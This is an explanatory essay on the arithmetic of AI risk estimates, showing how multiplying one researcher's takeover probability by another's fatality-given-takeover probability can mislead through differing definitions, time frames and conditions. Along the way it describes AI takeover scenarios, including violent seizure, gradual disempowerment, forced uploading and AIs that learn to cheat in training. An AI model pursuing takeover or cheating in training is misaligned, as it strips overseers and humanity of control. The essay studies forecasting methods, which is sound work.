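# Multiplying AI risk estimates that come from different people

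## How a takeover estimate and a fatality estimate come to be multiplied

People who study AI risk often estimate the probability that advanced AI kills most or all of humanity. Many of them do this by multiplying the probability of an AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not serve human intentions come to hold effectively all power, by the probability that people die if a takeover happens. This is sound when both probabilities come from one person's consistent set of beliefs. But often the takeover figure comes from one researcher and the fatality figure from another. The result, a cross-person product, may be a number that neither researcher believes.

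### An exchange on the EA Forum

A 2026 comment thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned with AI risk write, contains everything a reader needs to multiply a takeover estimate by a fatality estimate. The thread is under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a write-up of a poll from February of that year. Vasco Grilo, a regular commenter, put two questions to Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, an organization that works on keeping AI systems under control. Grilo asked how long Shlegeris expected the step from weak artificial general intelligence to superintelligence to take, as the forecasting site Metaculus defines those terms. He also asked for a best guess at the unconditional probability of human extinction in the next ten years.

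Shlegeris answered both questions partly by pointing to other people's work. On timing, he did not want to go through the fine print of the Metaculus question, and said that the published AI Futures Model was pretty similar to his views. On extinction, he put the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years at "like 35%" and added that "conditional on takeover, I mostly agree with this", linking to an essay by his colleague Ryan Greenblatt. He wrote that takeover was the main reason he expected massive human deaths in the coming decade.

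Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Greenblatt, the organization's chief scientist, considers what fraction of people would die if misaligned AI systems took over. He guesses that a takeover would have around a 25% chance of causing literal human extinction, and that around 50% of the people now alive would die in expectation. He warns that these are "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, Levin recalls that the notes prompted a lot of interesting discussion in the fall of 2025.

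Anyone who reads the comment and the essay together can now multiply:

- 35% × 25% = 8.75%, apparently the chance of a takeover that ends in extinction.
- 35% × 50% = 17.5%, apparently the share of living people whom a takeover will kill, in expectation.

Neither Shlegeris nor Greenblatt stated these products in the exchange. They are the reader's arithmetic.

The two products are also different kinds of quantity. The 8.75% is a probability, while the 17.5% is an expected share, which is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is. An expected share of 50% could come from a certainty that half of all people die, or from a 50% chance that everyone dies and a 50% chance that no one does. The reader can't tell from the figure alone which of these its author has in mind. The reader also can't add the two products together, because Greenblatt's 50% already includes the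 cases in which everyone dies.

Grilo asked Greenblatt over what period the 50% were supposed to die. Greenblatt replied that he imagined most of the deaths would happen within a few years of takeover, but that full extinction might take considerably longer. According to a footnote in the essay, it could take up to 300 years. So the 8.75% is not an estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years, which is what Grilo had asked Shlegeris for.

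### Degrees of belief and the chain rule

No AI takeover has ever happened, so nobody can count how often one leads to extinction. The probabilities here are degrees of belief, which measure how confident a particular person is. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, used bets to explain such probabilities in a guide for the reviewers of a report on AI risk by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Suppose someone can choose between winning $10,000 if a certain event happens and winning $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on 1. A person who prefers the die thinks the event is less than 10% likely. A probability defined this way can still be a poor estimate. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has put the danger at 10% to 20%, said that anybody who offers such a figure is just reporting a gut feeling, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

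Write T for a takeover and F for the fatal outcome. The joint probability P(T and F) is the probability that both happen. The conditional probability P(F | T) is the probability of F on the assumption that T happens, and the standard definition is

P(F | T) = P(T and F) / P(T), provided that P(T) is above zero.

Multiplying both sides by P(T) gives the chain rule:

P(T and F) = P(T) × P(F | T).

The rule does not require the two events to be independent, because the conditional probability already accounts for any dependence between them.

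For example, Ana has to change trains on a journey. She thinks there is a 30% chance that her first train will run late, and a 20% chance that she will miss her connection if it does, because in her experience delays on that line last about ten minutes. Her probability that both happen is therefore 0.30 × 0.20, or 6%. In a hundred such journeys, she would expect her first train to be late thirty times, and six of those delays to make her miss her connection.

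If Ana gave any other joint figure, she would contradict herself, as a bet shows. At her own odds, a ticket that pays $100 if the train is late and she misses the connection is worth $6. She could get the same payout in two steps. First she pays $6 for a ticket that pays $20 if the train is late (30% of $20 is $6). If it is late, she spends the $20 on a second ticket, at a price fixed beforehand, that pays $100 if she misses the connection. This costs her $6 and pays $100 in the same circumstances as the single ticket. If she valued the single ticket at $15, somebody could sell it to her at that price, buy the two-step version from her for $6, and keep $9 whatever the trains did. In this sense the chain rule is a theorem about one person's beliefs, and somebody whose three numbers break it has made a mistake.

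Ben is making the same journey, but he thinks the line is reliable and gives only a 5% chance of a late train. The delays he remembers were closures that lasted for hours, so he thinks a late train would make him miss the connection 90% of the time. His joint probability is 0.05 × 0.90, or 4.5%, which is close to Ana's 6%. Yet a reader who multiplies Ana's chance of a delay by Ben's chance of a missed connection given a delay gets 0.30 × 0.90, or 27%, more than four times what either of them believes. Multiplying Ben's chance of a delay by Ana's chance of a missed connection given a delay gives 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, less than a quarter of what either believes.

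Neither Ana nor Ben has made a mistake, and the reader's multiplication is correct too. What went wrong is that the reader assumed, without checking, that Ana would accept Ben's conditional probability. With subscripts for whose belief is whose, the gap between the cross-person product and Ana's own joint probability is

P_Ana(T) × [P_Ben(F | T) − P_Ana(F | T)].

The gap is zero only if the two conditionals are equal or Ana thinks T is impossible. No law of probability makes the conditionals equal, since two perfectly consistent people may disagree about anything the evidence leaves open. The chain rule follows from the definition of conditional probability when both estimates come from one person, but applying it to two people's estimates needs an extra premise about their beliefs, and the only way to establish that premise is to find out what they believe.

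There is a second limit on what the product covers, and it applies even to one person's numbers. Grilo asked for an unconditional probability of extinction, and people can also die out without a takeover. The full sum is

P(F) = P(T) × P(F | T) + P(not T) × P(F | not T).

If the chance of takeover is 35%, a 1% chance of extinction in the worlds without takeover would add 0.65 percentage points to the overall estimate. Shlegeris seems to think this addition is small, since he said takeover is the main mechanism behind the deaths he expects, but he put no number on it.

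### Four outcomes that run together

T and F can stand for several different things. A takeover concerns who holds power, and it may or may not kill anyone. Disempowerment means humanity permanently loses control over its future, whether or not anyone dies. Extinction means no humans survive. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

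Takeover, extinction and existential risk overlap but are not the same. The forum post *AGI catastrophe and takeover* treats extinction as narrower than existential risk, because extinction leaves out permanent disempowerment, and takeover as broader than existential risk. A human-made pandemic could cause extinction without a takeover. Some people also would not count every disempowerment as a catastrophe, because a future that humans do not control might still preserve much of what they value.

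The survey under which Grilo and Shlegeris were writing combined two of these outcomes in one number. The organizers asked people attending a summit on existential risk for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organizers share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment; another thought full extinction fairly hard to bring about. These figures are unsuitable as a takeover probability to multiply by Greenblatt's 25%, because they already include whatever extinction the respondents expect. Multiplying would apply a discount for survival to a number that is partly the probability of extinction. People who give such estimates also define each outcome differently, even when they use the same word, "takeover".

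### Why people borrow a factor

Most public estimates are single figures. People in the field use "p(doom)" as shorthand for the probability that AI causes some kind of doomsday. According to Axios, some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Elon Musk has put the number at around 20%. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has gone as high as 99.99%. None of these figures is split into a chance of takeover and a chance of death given takeover, so a reader who wants to know about deaths in particular has to find the missing factor elsewhere.

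Sometimes both estimates come from the same person. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* records that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has published a 22% probability of AI takeover and a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. The 20% covers deaths from any cause in that period, not only from a takeover. Dividing 20 by 22 gives about 91%, but that would be Christiano's probability that a takeover kills most people only if every scenario in which most humans die in that period were also a takeover scenario.

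Greenblatt has also given a takeover figure, but not in the essay. When Dwarkesh Patel asked about the chance of takeover by 2040 in the podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Greenblatt answered "Maybe around 35 or 40%". A reader can therefore multiply Greenblatt's own numbers and get between 8.75% and 10%. The calculation is still the reader's, and it combines answers Greenblatt gave on different occasions, but it doesn't require guessing whether one person shares another's beliefs.

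Another reason to borrow an estimate is that the two questions call for different knowledge. In the interview with Patel, Greenblatt's argument for takeover involves AI systems that learn to cheat in training, companies that patch over the incidents, and competition that keeps anyone from slowing down. Somebody could master all of this and still have little idea how many people would survive a takeover. That depends partly on what the AI systems would want and what they would have to give up to spare people, which are the subject of the Redwood Research essay. It is therefore natural to take each estimate from whoever has thought hardest about that question.

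The comparison makes the practice look sounder than it is, though. A beam has the same strength whoever measures it, and the handbook gives the test conditions. A probability of death given takeover is an average over the kinds of takeover its author considers likely, and someone else may consider quite different kinds likely. Ben's 90% was likewise reasonable for the delays Ben had in mind but no use for the ones Ana had in mind.

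### When borrowing does no harm

Multiplying one person's probability of takeover by another's probability of deaths given takeover is harmless if both mean the same events and dates, and the first person would accept the second's conditional probability. By the chain rule, the product is then the first person's joint probability. Likewise, if Greenblatt would accept Shlegeris's 35% for takeover, the product is Greenblatt's joint probability, whatever Shlegeris thinks about deaths.

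The forum exchange comes closer to this than most borrowing does. Shlegeris and Greenblatt work together, and Shlegeris himself linked to the essay. His comment doesn't define takeover, but the essay does, so it is fair to guess that he had a similar definition in mind. Their takeover estimates are also close. Shlegeris gives 35% within ten years, and Greenblatt gives 35% to 40% by 2040, a period about four years longer. The time frames for takeover and extinction fit less well, because Shlegeris's takeover estimate covers ten years, while the extinction estimate includes deaths up to three centuries after a takeover.

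Shlegeris wrote that he "mostly" agreed with the essay, which contains a line of reasoning and several estimates, but he did not mention the 25% specifically. His own estimate of the chance of extinction given takeover may therefore differ from Greenblatt's. If it were 10%, his joint probability would be 3.5%, and if it were 50%, 17.5%. Greenblatt thinks that whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction probably shouldn't much change what people do. Two colleagues who share that view could hold quite different estimates and see no need to argue about them.

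So 8.75% is a fair rough guess at the probability Shlegeris gives to a takeover that eventually ends in extinction, but the inputs are too imprecise to justify two decimal places. If "like" and "around" allow even modest ranges of 30% to 40% for takeover and 20% to 30% for extinction given takeover, the product ranges from 6% to 12%. If Shlegeris gave his own probability of extinction given a takeover, nobody would need to borrow someone else's.

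## When the two people mean different events

Shlegeris linked to the essay that defines Greenblatt's terms, but most people who borrow an estimate have only the number. Published estimates often refer to different events, even when the people who made them hold similar beliefs.

Paul Christiano's 2023 estimates all come from one post, so they show how much the choice of event matters. Besides the 22% for takeover and the 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, he gave an 11% chance that most humans die because of a takeover, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within those ten years. He asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% the next. Still, the highest estimate is more than four times the lowest, and a journalist could quote any of them as his "p(doom)".

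### What counts as a takeover

Greenblatt and Christiano both use the word "takeover", while Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks whether AI systems that seek power in unintended ways will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. Each of the three counts a different set of outcomes.

| Author | What has to happen | Where the boundary lies |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research | AIs that flagrantly defy their developers' intentions, and that no other human group controls, seize effectively all power | Leaves out power that AIs gain through deals with humans which the AIs largely keep, and futures where digital post-humans hold an appreciable share of power |
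| Christiano, 2023 | AI systems govern the world, and humans failed to build ones that share their values or care a lot about helping them | Includes takeovers by AIs that earlier AIs built, which make up 7 of the 22 percentage points |
| Carlsmith | AI systems' misaligned power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all humans | Leaves out a future in which people knowingly choose to share power with AI |

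All three would count a violent seizure of power by AIs that nobody controls. They may disagree about nonviolent cases. For example, AI systems might obtain legal rights, compete in the economy, keep their contracts and end up with nearly all the power. This probably counts as a takeover for Christiano, since AIs without human values would then govern the world. It counts for Carlsmith if people never intended it and can't reverse it. Greenblatt's essay seems to exclude it, because the AIs gained their power through trade and honored their agreements.

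Greenblatt had used a different definition in March 2024, when he listed scenarios he would call existential catastrophes due to AI takeover in comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*. In one, AIs negotiate for legal rights, compete peacefully, respect the clearest kinds of property rights, and eventually acquire most power through their labor. He acknowledged that people might disagree about how bad this is, since everyone alive could live out a full life with reasonable resources.

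A peaceful takeover might kill few people, so an author who excludes such cases will tend to give takeover a lower probability and a higher death rate than an author who includes them. Both conventions are reasonable, but a reader who multiplies the second author's probability by the first author's death rate is treating peaceful takeovers as though they were violent.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, found takeover hard to turn into a survey question. In 2023 it spent eight weeks investigating why 11 people worried about AI disagreed with 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions). It asked both groups by what year AI would have "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger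 and colleagues, the median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Greenblatt asked whether the question covered people who defer to AI advisers that really do represent their interests, or people who slowly enhance themselves into artificial intelligences. Josh Rosenberg replied that it allowed for the first case and was ambiguous about the second. The event is therefore broader than any in the table, and it includes some futures that people might choose.

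The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders had a similar problem with the phrase "permanent human disempowerment". One respondent did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of today's kind were around. Another took the phrase to mean that few or none of our values survive, and excluded the case where humanity deliberately hands over to a successor species that keeps many of them. A third found the phrase hard to define, and asked how far most people control what they do with their time even now. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nobody can tell how much of that spread comes from different readings of the phrase rather than different expectations about the future.

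### When one definition contains the other

A difference in definitions can make the product wrong even when two people agree about everything that might happen. Suppose Carla and Dev both think there is a 20% chance that AIs seize power violently, which would be fatal to humanity half the time, and a 15% chance that humans lose control gradually, which would be fatal 10% of the time. Carla calls both of these a takeover, so her probability of takeover is 35%. Dev uses the word only for the violent kind, so his probability of a fatal outcome given takeover is 50%.

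A reader who multiplies Carla's 35% by Dev's 50% gets 17.5%. What Carla and Dev both believe is

0.20 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 11.5%.

Write B for the broad event, N for the narrow event inside it, and F for the fatal outcome. Then

P(B and F) = P(N) × P(F | N) + P(B but not N) × P(F | B but not N).

The reader has in effect used P(F | N) in both terms. This makes the result too high by

P(B but not N) × [P(F | N) − P(F | B but not N)],

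which here is 0.15 × 0.40, or 6 percentage points.

The mismatch can also make the product too low. Carla's probability of a fatal outcome given takeover is 11.5 / 35, or about 33%. Multiplying Dev's 20% by Carla's 33% gives 6.6%, although both of them put the chance of a fatal violent takeover at 10%. The size of the error depends on how much of the broad event lies outside the narrow one and on how much less deadly that part is. If the two kinds of takeover were equally deadly, there would be no error.

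Multiplying Christiano's 22% chance of AI takeover by Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction given takeover gives 5.5%. Christiano's figure may include takeovers of the kind Greenblatt leaves out. If those are less likely to cause extinction, 5.5% is too high even for someone who accepts both estimates. Correcting it would require breaking down the 22% by how the AIs came to power, but Christiano broke it down by who built them.

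### What counts as death

The fatal outcome varies at least as much. Besides the study of concerned people and skeptics, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 forecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly moved either side. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI questions with the institute, gives the medians for two outcomes. With these, there are at least six measures of death in circulation:

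| Outcome | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of living people who die | Redwood Research | around 50%, given takeover |
| Every human dies | Redwood Research | around 25%, given takeover |
| More than half of humans die | Christiano, 2023 | 11% because of takeover |
| More than 60% die within five years | Rosenberg and colleagues | 32% (concerned), 1% (skeptics), by 2100 |
| More than 10% die within five years | Hadshar | 12% (AI experts), 2.13% (superforecasters), by 2100 |
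| Population falls below 5,000 | Hadshar | 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters), by 2100 |

The first and third rows are easy to confuse because both give 50%. Dividing Christiano's 11% by his 22% gives a 50% chance that most people die if there is a takeover, or slightly more if some of the deaths come after his ten-year window. Greenblatt's 50% is the average share of people who would die in a takeover.

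If there is a 50% chance that more than half of humanity dies, the expected share of humanity that dies could be anywhere from just over 25% to 75%. The low end assumes that barely more than half die whenever the threshold is passed and nobody dies otherwise, and the high end assumes that everyone dies when it is passed and exactly half die otherwise. Christiano told a reader that his own expected share was fairly close to his probability that more than half die, so he and Greenblatt may well agree, but nobody could have learned that from the two 50% figures alone.

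An expected share says even less about extinction. Let e be the probability that everyone dies, and m the average share who die in all other cases. Then

expected share = e + (1 − e) × m.

If the expected share is 50%, e can be anything from zero to 50%, because with a higher e, extinction alone would push the expected share above 50%. Greenblatt's view is roughly that e is 25% and m is one third. Reading his 50% as a chance of extinction therefore assumes the highest possible e, which is about twice his estimate.

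Even careful writers mix up these measures. Christiano wrote his post partly to separate dying from having a bad future. In it he gives a 9% chance that most humans die for reasons other than takeover, and a few lines later he lists the same 9% as "additional extinction probability". When a reader asked about this, he said he had been imprecise and had assumed the two probabilities were very similar.

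In the tournament, estimates depended heavily on the threshold, even when the same people answered about the same date. The AI experts' median probability of more than 10% of people dying is four times their median for the population falling below 5,000. For superforecasters, the ratio is between five and six. Some teams argued that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to spend the considerable resources needed to kill them. Someone who finds this convincing can expect an enormous death toll and still think extinction is unlikely.

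Greenblatt also uses "death" in an unusual way. He counts a person as dead if an AI modifies them without their informed consent in a way that they would consider as bad as death, or that makes them an extremely different person. He counts uploading, in which a computer emulates a digitized brain, as death if the person would object to it on reflection. An AI that rewired every brain to approve of it would therefore have caused extinction in Greenblatt's sense, even if all eight billion bodies were still alive. That outcome would not count in the tournament, which asked forecasters about a population below 5,000. If everyone had gladly become software, there would be no biological humans left, but Greenblatt would not call that extinction.

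He considers the brain-rewiring case unlikely, and puts only a 4% chance on extinction caused by AIs that actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition. Forced uploading may matter more. He thinks keeping people alive only as uploads might take something like a thousandth of the resources needed to preserve the Earth, so an AI that cared very slightly about humans might choose it. How many deaths that involves depends on how many people would mind being uploaded.

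### Catastrophe without a death toll

In the last of his argument's six stages, Carlsmith gives a 95% probability that permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans, if it happens, would be an existential catastrophe. This is not a fatality rate, because a drastic loss of humanity's future prospects counts as an existential catastrophe even if everyone alive survives. Multiplying a 35% chance of takeover by 95% gives 33%, a rough estimate of the chance that AI ruins humanity's long-term prospects. The 8.75% from the forum exchange is instead an estimate of the chance of extinction.

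The remaining 5% is also unrelated to survival and covers the possibility that disempowerment isn't so bad. Carlsmith mentions a few reasons someone might think so, such as that intelligent systems might converge on similar goals, or that the AIs in charge might be conscious and live good lives. He thinks the idea that systems will converge because those goals are "intrinsically right" is a bad reason for optimism, and he admits that he hasn't thought much about the 95%.

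Comparisons of published estimates tend to put these numbers side by side. Hadshar lists Carlsmith's overall 5% chance of existential catastrophe in a table of extinction forecasts, and lists a figure of about 14% next to forecasts that over 10% of humanity will die. That 14% is the probability of Carlsmith's first four stages, which end with AI systems doing more than a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. Hadshar warns that the definitions differ and gives the details in footnotes, but a reader who copies a number from the table will probably leave out the footnote.

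Other researchers use "existential catastrophe" for something much narrower. In the study of concerned people and skeptics, Rosenberg and colleagues counted only two outcomes:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- Civilization collapses beyond recovery, so that for at least a million years either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stays below one million.

Rosenberg explained in the comments that the team had wanted a definition closer to the loss of humanity's long-term potential, but had struggled to find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether that had happened. Advisers from the concerned side thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of what worried them. The compromise is sensible, although the million-year condition can't be verified in practice.

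Greenblatt objected that the definition probably covered "only around 1/4" of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI takeover. By default, he expects the economy to grow enormously after a takeover and whoever is in power to keep some humans around. The definition would exclude a takeover in which AIs killed billions of people while economic output soared. It would also exclude one in which they killed all but a few hundred thousand people, froze some of them, and later restored a human population.

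That quarter describes Greenblatt's beliefs, and applying it to anyone else's would be a mistake. The concerned group's median for the narrow event was 20% by the end of the study. If they also thought the narrow event was a quarter of the total, they would have to put the total at 80%. Greenblatt himself noticed that they seemed to disagree with him, because their median for more than 60% of humanity dying was 32%. Like the median of the leaders' survey, their 20% can't be used as a probability of takeover, because it already leaves out most of the futures in which people survive.

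No fixed factor converts estimates under the narrow definition into estimates under the broader ones. Changing the event from existential catastrophe to the death of more than 60% of people multiplies the concerned group's median by 1.6 and the skeptics' by about eight. One concerned participant lowered the forecast of existential catastrophe during the study after moving some probability to AI takeover, a change that could be mistaken for good news if only the first number were reported. When the researchers asked about any of several bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low average well-being, the concerned group's median was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%. The longer period explains part of that convergence.

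Using the word "doom" does not ensure that two people mean the same event. In *quick polls on agi doom*, readers of the EA Forum chose the mildest scenario they would still call doom, from a list that ran from mass suffering to rising inequality in a richer world. Of the 21 who answered, about 80% did not count disempowerment. The sample is tiny and self-selected, but the result clashes with the wording of the 2026 leaders' survey, in which permanent disempowerment counts in full. One participant, who thought disempowerment 60% likely and mass death much less likely, pointed out that the estimate of doom for someone with those views depends almost entirely on whether disempowerment counts.

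### Deaths that need no takeover

Multiplying the probability of an AI takeover by the probability of mass death given takeover leaves out deaths that happen without a takeover, even when both people mean the same events. Shlegeris gave no estimate for these deaths. Christiano put the chance that most humans die without a takeover at 9%, for example through more destructive wars or terrorism, either as a direct result of building AI or during the period of rapid change soon afterwards. He put the chance that most humans die because of a takeover at 11%, for a total of 20%. Multiplying his own two takeover estimates gives only the 11%, which leaves out nearly half of his total.

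Whether those other deaths count as deaths "from AI" also depends on the definition. If AI speeds up technology in general and some other invention then kills most people, Christiano wouldn't say that AI killed them, though he doubts that most people would find the distinction comforting. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) estimated the probability that more than 10% of humanity would die within a five-year period, once for catastrophes that AI causes and once for catastrophes of any kind. Assuming rapid AI progress, the medians by 2100 were 10% and 15%. Some of the experts argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it, while others thought the routes that don't involve AI were large risks too. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same war with the same death toll,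 and only one of them would include it in the risk from AI.

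## When the two numbers cover different periods or conditions

Two people can estimate the chances of the same events and still give numbers that can't simply be multiplied, because the numbers cover different periods or because one person assumes something the other doesn't. Shlegeris's 35% covers takeovers within ten years, while Greenblatt's 25% covers extinctions up to 300 years after a takeover. Their product, 8.75%, is therefore too high as the chance that a takeover causes extinction within the ten years, because some of the extinctions it counts would happen later.

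### Counting the time that is left

To find the chance of extinction by a deadline, a reader has to go through the possible takeover dates. For each year, the reader multiplies the chance of a takeover in that year by the chance that extinction follows before the deadline, and then adds up the results:

P(extinction through takeover by year D) = sum over t, from 1 to D, of P(takeover in year t) × P(extinction within D − t years | takeover in year t).

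With a ten-year deadline, a takeover in year 2 leaves eight years for extinction to follow, and a takeover in year 9 leaves one.

Neither Shlegeris nor Greenblatt gave numbers for the delay, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a takeover is equally likely at any point in the ten years, which makes 3.5% a year, and that a quarter of takeovers eventually end in extinction. Suppose also that in those cases extinction has the same chance of arriving in every year after the takeover, with an average wait of m years. The share that arrives within s years is then 1 − e^(−s/m), and averaging this over all the takeover dates gives

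ten-year risk = 0.35 × 0.25 × [1 − (m/10) × (1 − e^(−10/m))].

| Average delay from takeover to extinction | Share of these extinctions that fall within the ten years | Ten-year extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| None (the plain product) | 100% | 8.75% |
| 2 years | 80% | 7.0% |
| 5 years | 57% | 5.0% |
| 20 years | 21% | 1.9% |
| 50 years | 9% | 0.8% |

The ten-year extinction risk depends on more than the average delay. If extinction always came exactly 20 years after takeover, the ten-year risk would be zero. The 1.9% in the table comes entirely from cases that go much faster than average. The risk also depends on when takeover happens. Spreading takeovers evenly over the ten years probably puts too many in the early years, because AI systems are getting more capable. If the whole 35% were spread evenly over the last five years instead, the ten-year extinction risk would be 5.5% with an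 average delay of two years and 1.0% with an average delay of 20 years.

Greenblatt expects most deaths to come early and full extinction perhaps much later, so counting only the first decade reduces the two products from the forum exchange by different amounts. If deaths are delayed by two years on average, the expected share of people killed is 17.5% overall and about 14% within the decade. If the last survivors die after an average delay of 20 years, the chance of extinction is 8.75% overall and 1.9% within the decade. In Redwood Research's essay, about 15 of the 25 percentage points for extinction come from industrial expansion after the takeover, so the chance of extinction within the decade depends a good deal on how quickly the AIs would build.

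Subtracting one published date from another can give a badly wrong estimate of the delay between two events. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives Greenblatt's forecasts for two milestones. The first comes when a leading AI company would do better to fire everyone working on AI research than to go back to 2020-era AI. The second is AI that at least matches top human experts at practically any intellectual work. His median dates for the two are about 3.5 years apart, yet if the first milestone comes before 2035, his median wait for the second is only about 1.75 years. One reason is that each step has some chance of taking a very long time, and these chances add up to push the later median further out. Another is that he expects the second step to be faster if the first is fast. Takeover and extinction may be linked in the same way, which is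 why the second factor in the formula depends on the year of the takeover.

### Deadlines and clocks

Writers lose track of periods even when they aren't multiplying estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes his words about the next decade but a few lines later describes the figure as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. That shortens the period from ten years to a little over four. If the risk were spread evenly over the decade, only about four of the ten percentage points would fall before the end of 2030, and fewer if the risk grows as AI gets more powerful.

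Hubinger's figure is a direct estimate of the chance that everyone will be dead by 2036, so the right comparison is with the ten-year risk in the table. Although Hubinger's figure looks close to the 8.75%, the ten-year risk could easily be a fifth of 8.75%.

Two estimates that cover different periods can sometimes still support a firm conclusion. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports on the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast the chance of various AI disasters. They put the chance that AI kills around a billion people by 2050 at under 5%. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans by 2036 at above 10%. Killing all humans by 2036 would include killing a billion people by 2050, so Hubinger's probability for the second event must also be above 10%. Hubinger and the AI forecasters therefore disagree, and adjusting the dates would only widen the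 gap. If Hubinger's estimate had covered the longer period and the AI forecasters' estimate the shorter one, the same two numbers might have been compatible.

Some estimates have no calendar date. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* records Christiano's 20% chance of mass death, which covers the ten years after people build powerful AI. If they build it in 2045, the period runs to 2055. To turn the 20% into a chance of mass death by 2036, a reader would need a probability for each year in which people might build powerful AI, and then the same kind of sum as for takeover and extinction. Christiano's 22% for takeover has no deadline.

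### Whether anyone builds advanced AI

An estimate can also depend on a condition that people leave out when they quote it. In 2022 Future Matters, a newsletter about humanity's long-term future, summarized the forecasts of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records. The group gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI and a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. The newsletter originally concluded that takeover made up roughly two-thirds (25 divided by 38) of the group's overall AI risk.

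The 38%, however, assumed that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, and the 25% did not. It already allowed for the possibility that nobody builds AI capable of taking over. Eli Lifland, who had collected the forecasts, pointed out the mistake and suggested a repair. The group had put the chance of transformative AI by 2100, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, at 81%. If a takeover requires such AI, the chance of takeover given that it arrives is

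0.25 / 0.81 = 31%,

and 31 divided by 38 is about 82%. The newsletter's editors thanked Lifland and changed the text, which now gives roughly four fifths.

This is much better than two-thirds, but the dates still don't match. The 31% assumes transformative AI by 2100, while the 38% assumes AGI by 2070, under a somewhat different definition. The group also gave a 73% chance of AGI by 2100. Dividing by 73% instead of 81% makes the chance of takeover 34%, and takeover's share of the risk 90%.

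The earlier date could matter as much as the definition. Suppose, hypothetically, that the 81% consists of a 60% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2070 and a 21% chance between then and 2100. If AI that arrives after 2070 leads to takeover only 15% of the time, because people have had longer to prepare, AI that arrives by 2070 must do so about 36.4% of the time to keep the total at 25%. Takeover's share of the risk is then 36.4 / 38, or about 96%. If later AI were more dangerous than earlier AI, the share would be below 82%. The endpoints also differ, since the 25% covers takeovers up to 2100 and the 38% has no deadline for the catastrophe.

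The same confusion can spoil a product. Suppose Elena and Farid both think there is a 60% chance that people build advanced AI this century, a 50% chance that it takes over if they do, and a 40% chance that a takeover kills everyone. For both of them, the chance of extinction through takeover is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 12%.

Elena reports a 30% chance of takeover this century, which already includes the 60% chance that someone builds advanced AI. When asked how likely AI is to be deadly, Farid multiplies his 40% estimate by the same 60% and reports 24%. A reader who multiplies 30% by 24% gets 7.2%, which discounts twice for the chance that nobody builds advanced AI.

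Now suppose Elena reports 50% and Farid 40%, both assuming that advanced AI arrives. Multiplying these gives 20%. That is the probability of extinction if advanced AI arrives, but it is too high for the probability of extinction this century, because neither estimate accounts for the chance that the AI never arrives. The same beliefs can therefore produce 7.2%, 12% or 20%, depending on whether both, one or neither of the estimates includes the 60% chance that advanced AI arrives.

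The forum exchange avoids this problem. Shlegeris estimated the chance of takeover in the next ten years without assuming any particular progress in AI, so his figure already includes the chance that advanced AI is built. Greenblatt's 25% assumes a takeover has happened, so multiplying the two counts that chance only once. Combining a figure like Shlegeris's with an answer to "how dangerous would superintelligence be?" is riskier, because people may or may not include the chance that superintelligence arrives in their answer.

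### Conditions that go without saying

Estimates of AI progress often assume that nothing interrupts it. Samotsvety set aside the possibility that some other catastrophe comes before AI capable of a takeover in its 25% estimate, but accounted for it in its 38% estimate. This probably makes little difference. With a 5% chance of such a catastrophe, the 25% would fall to just under 24%.

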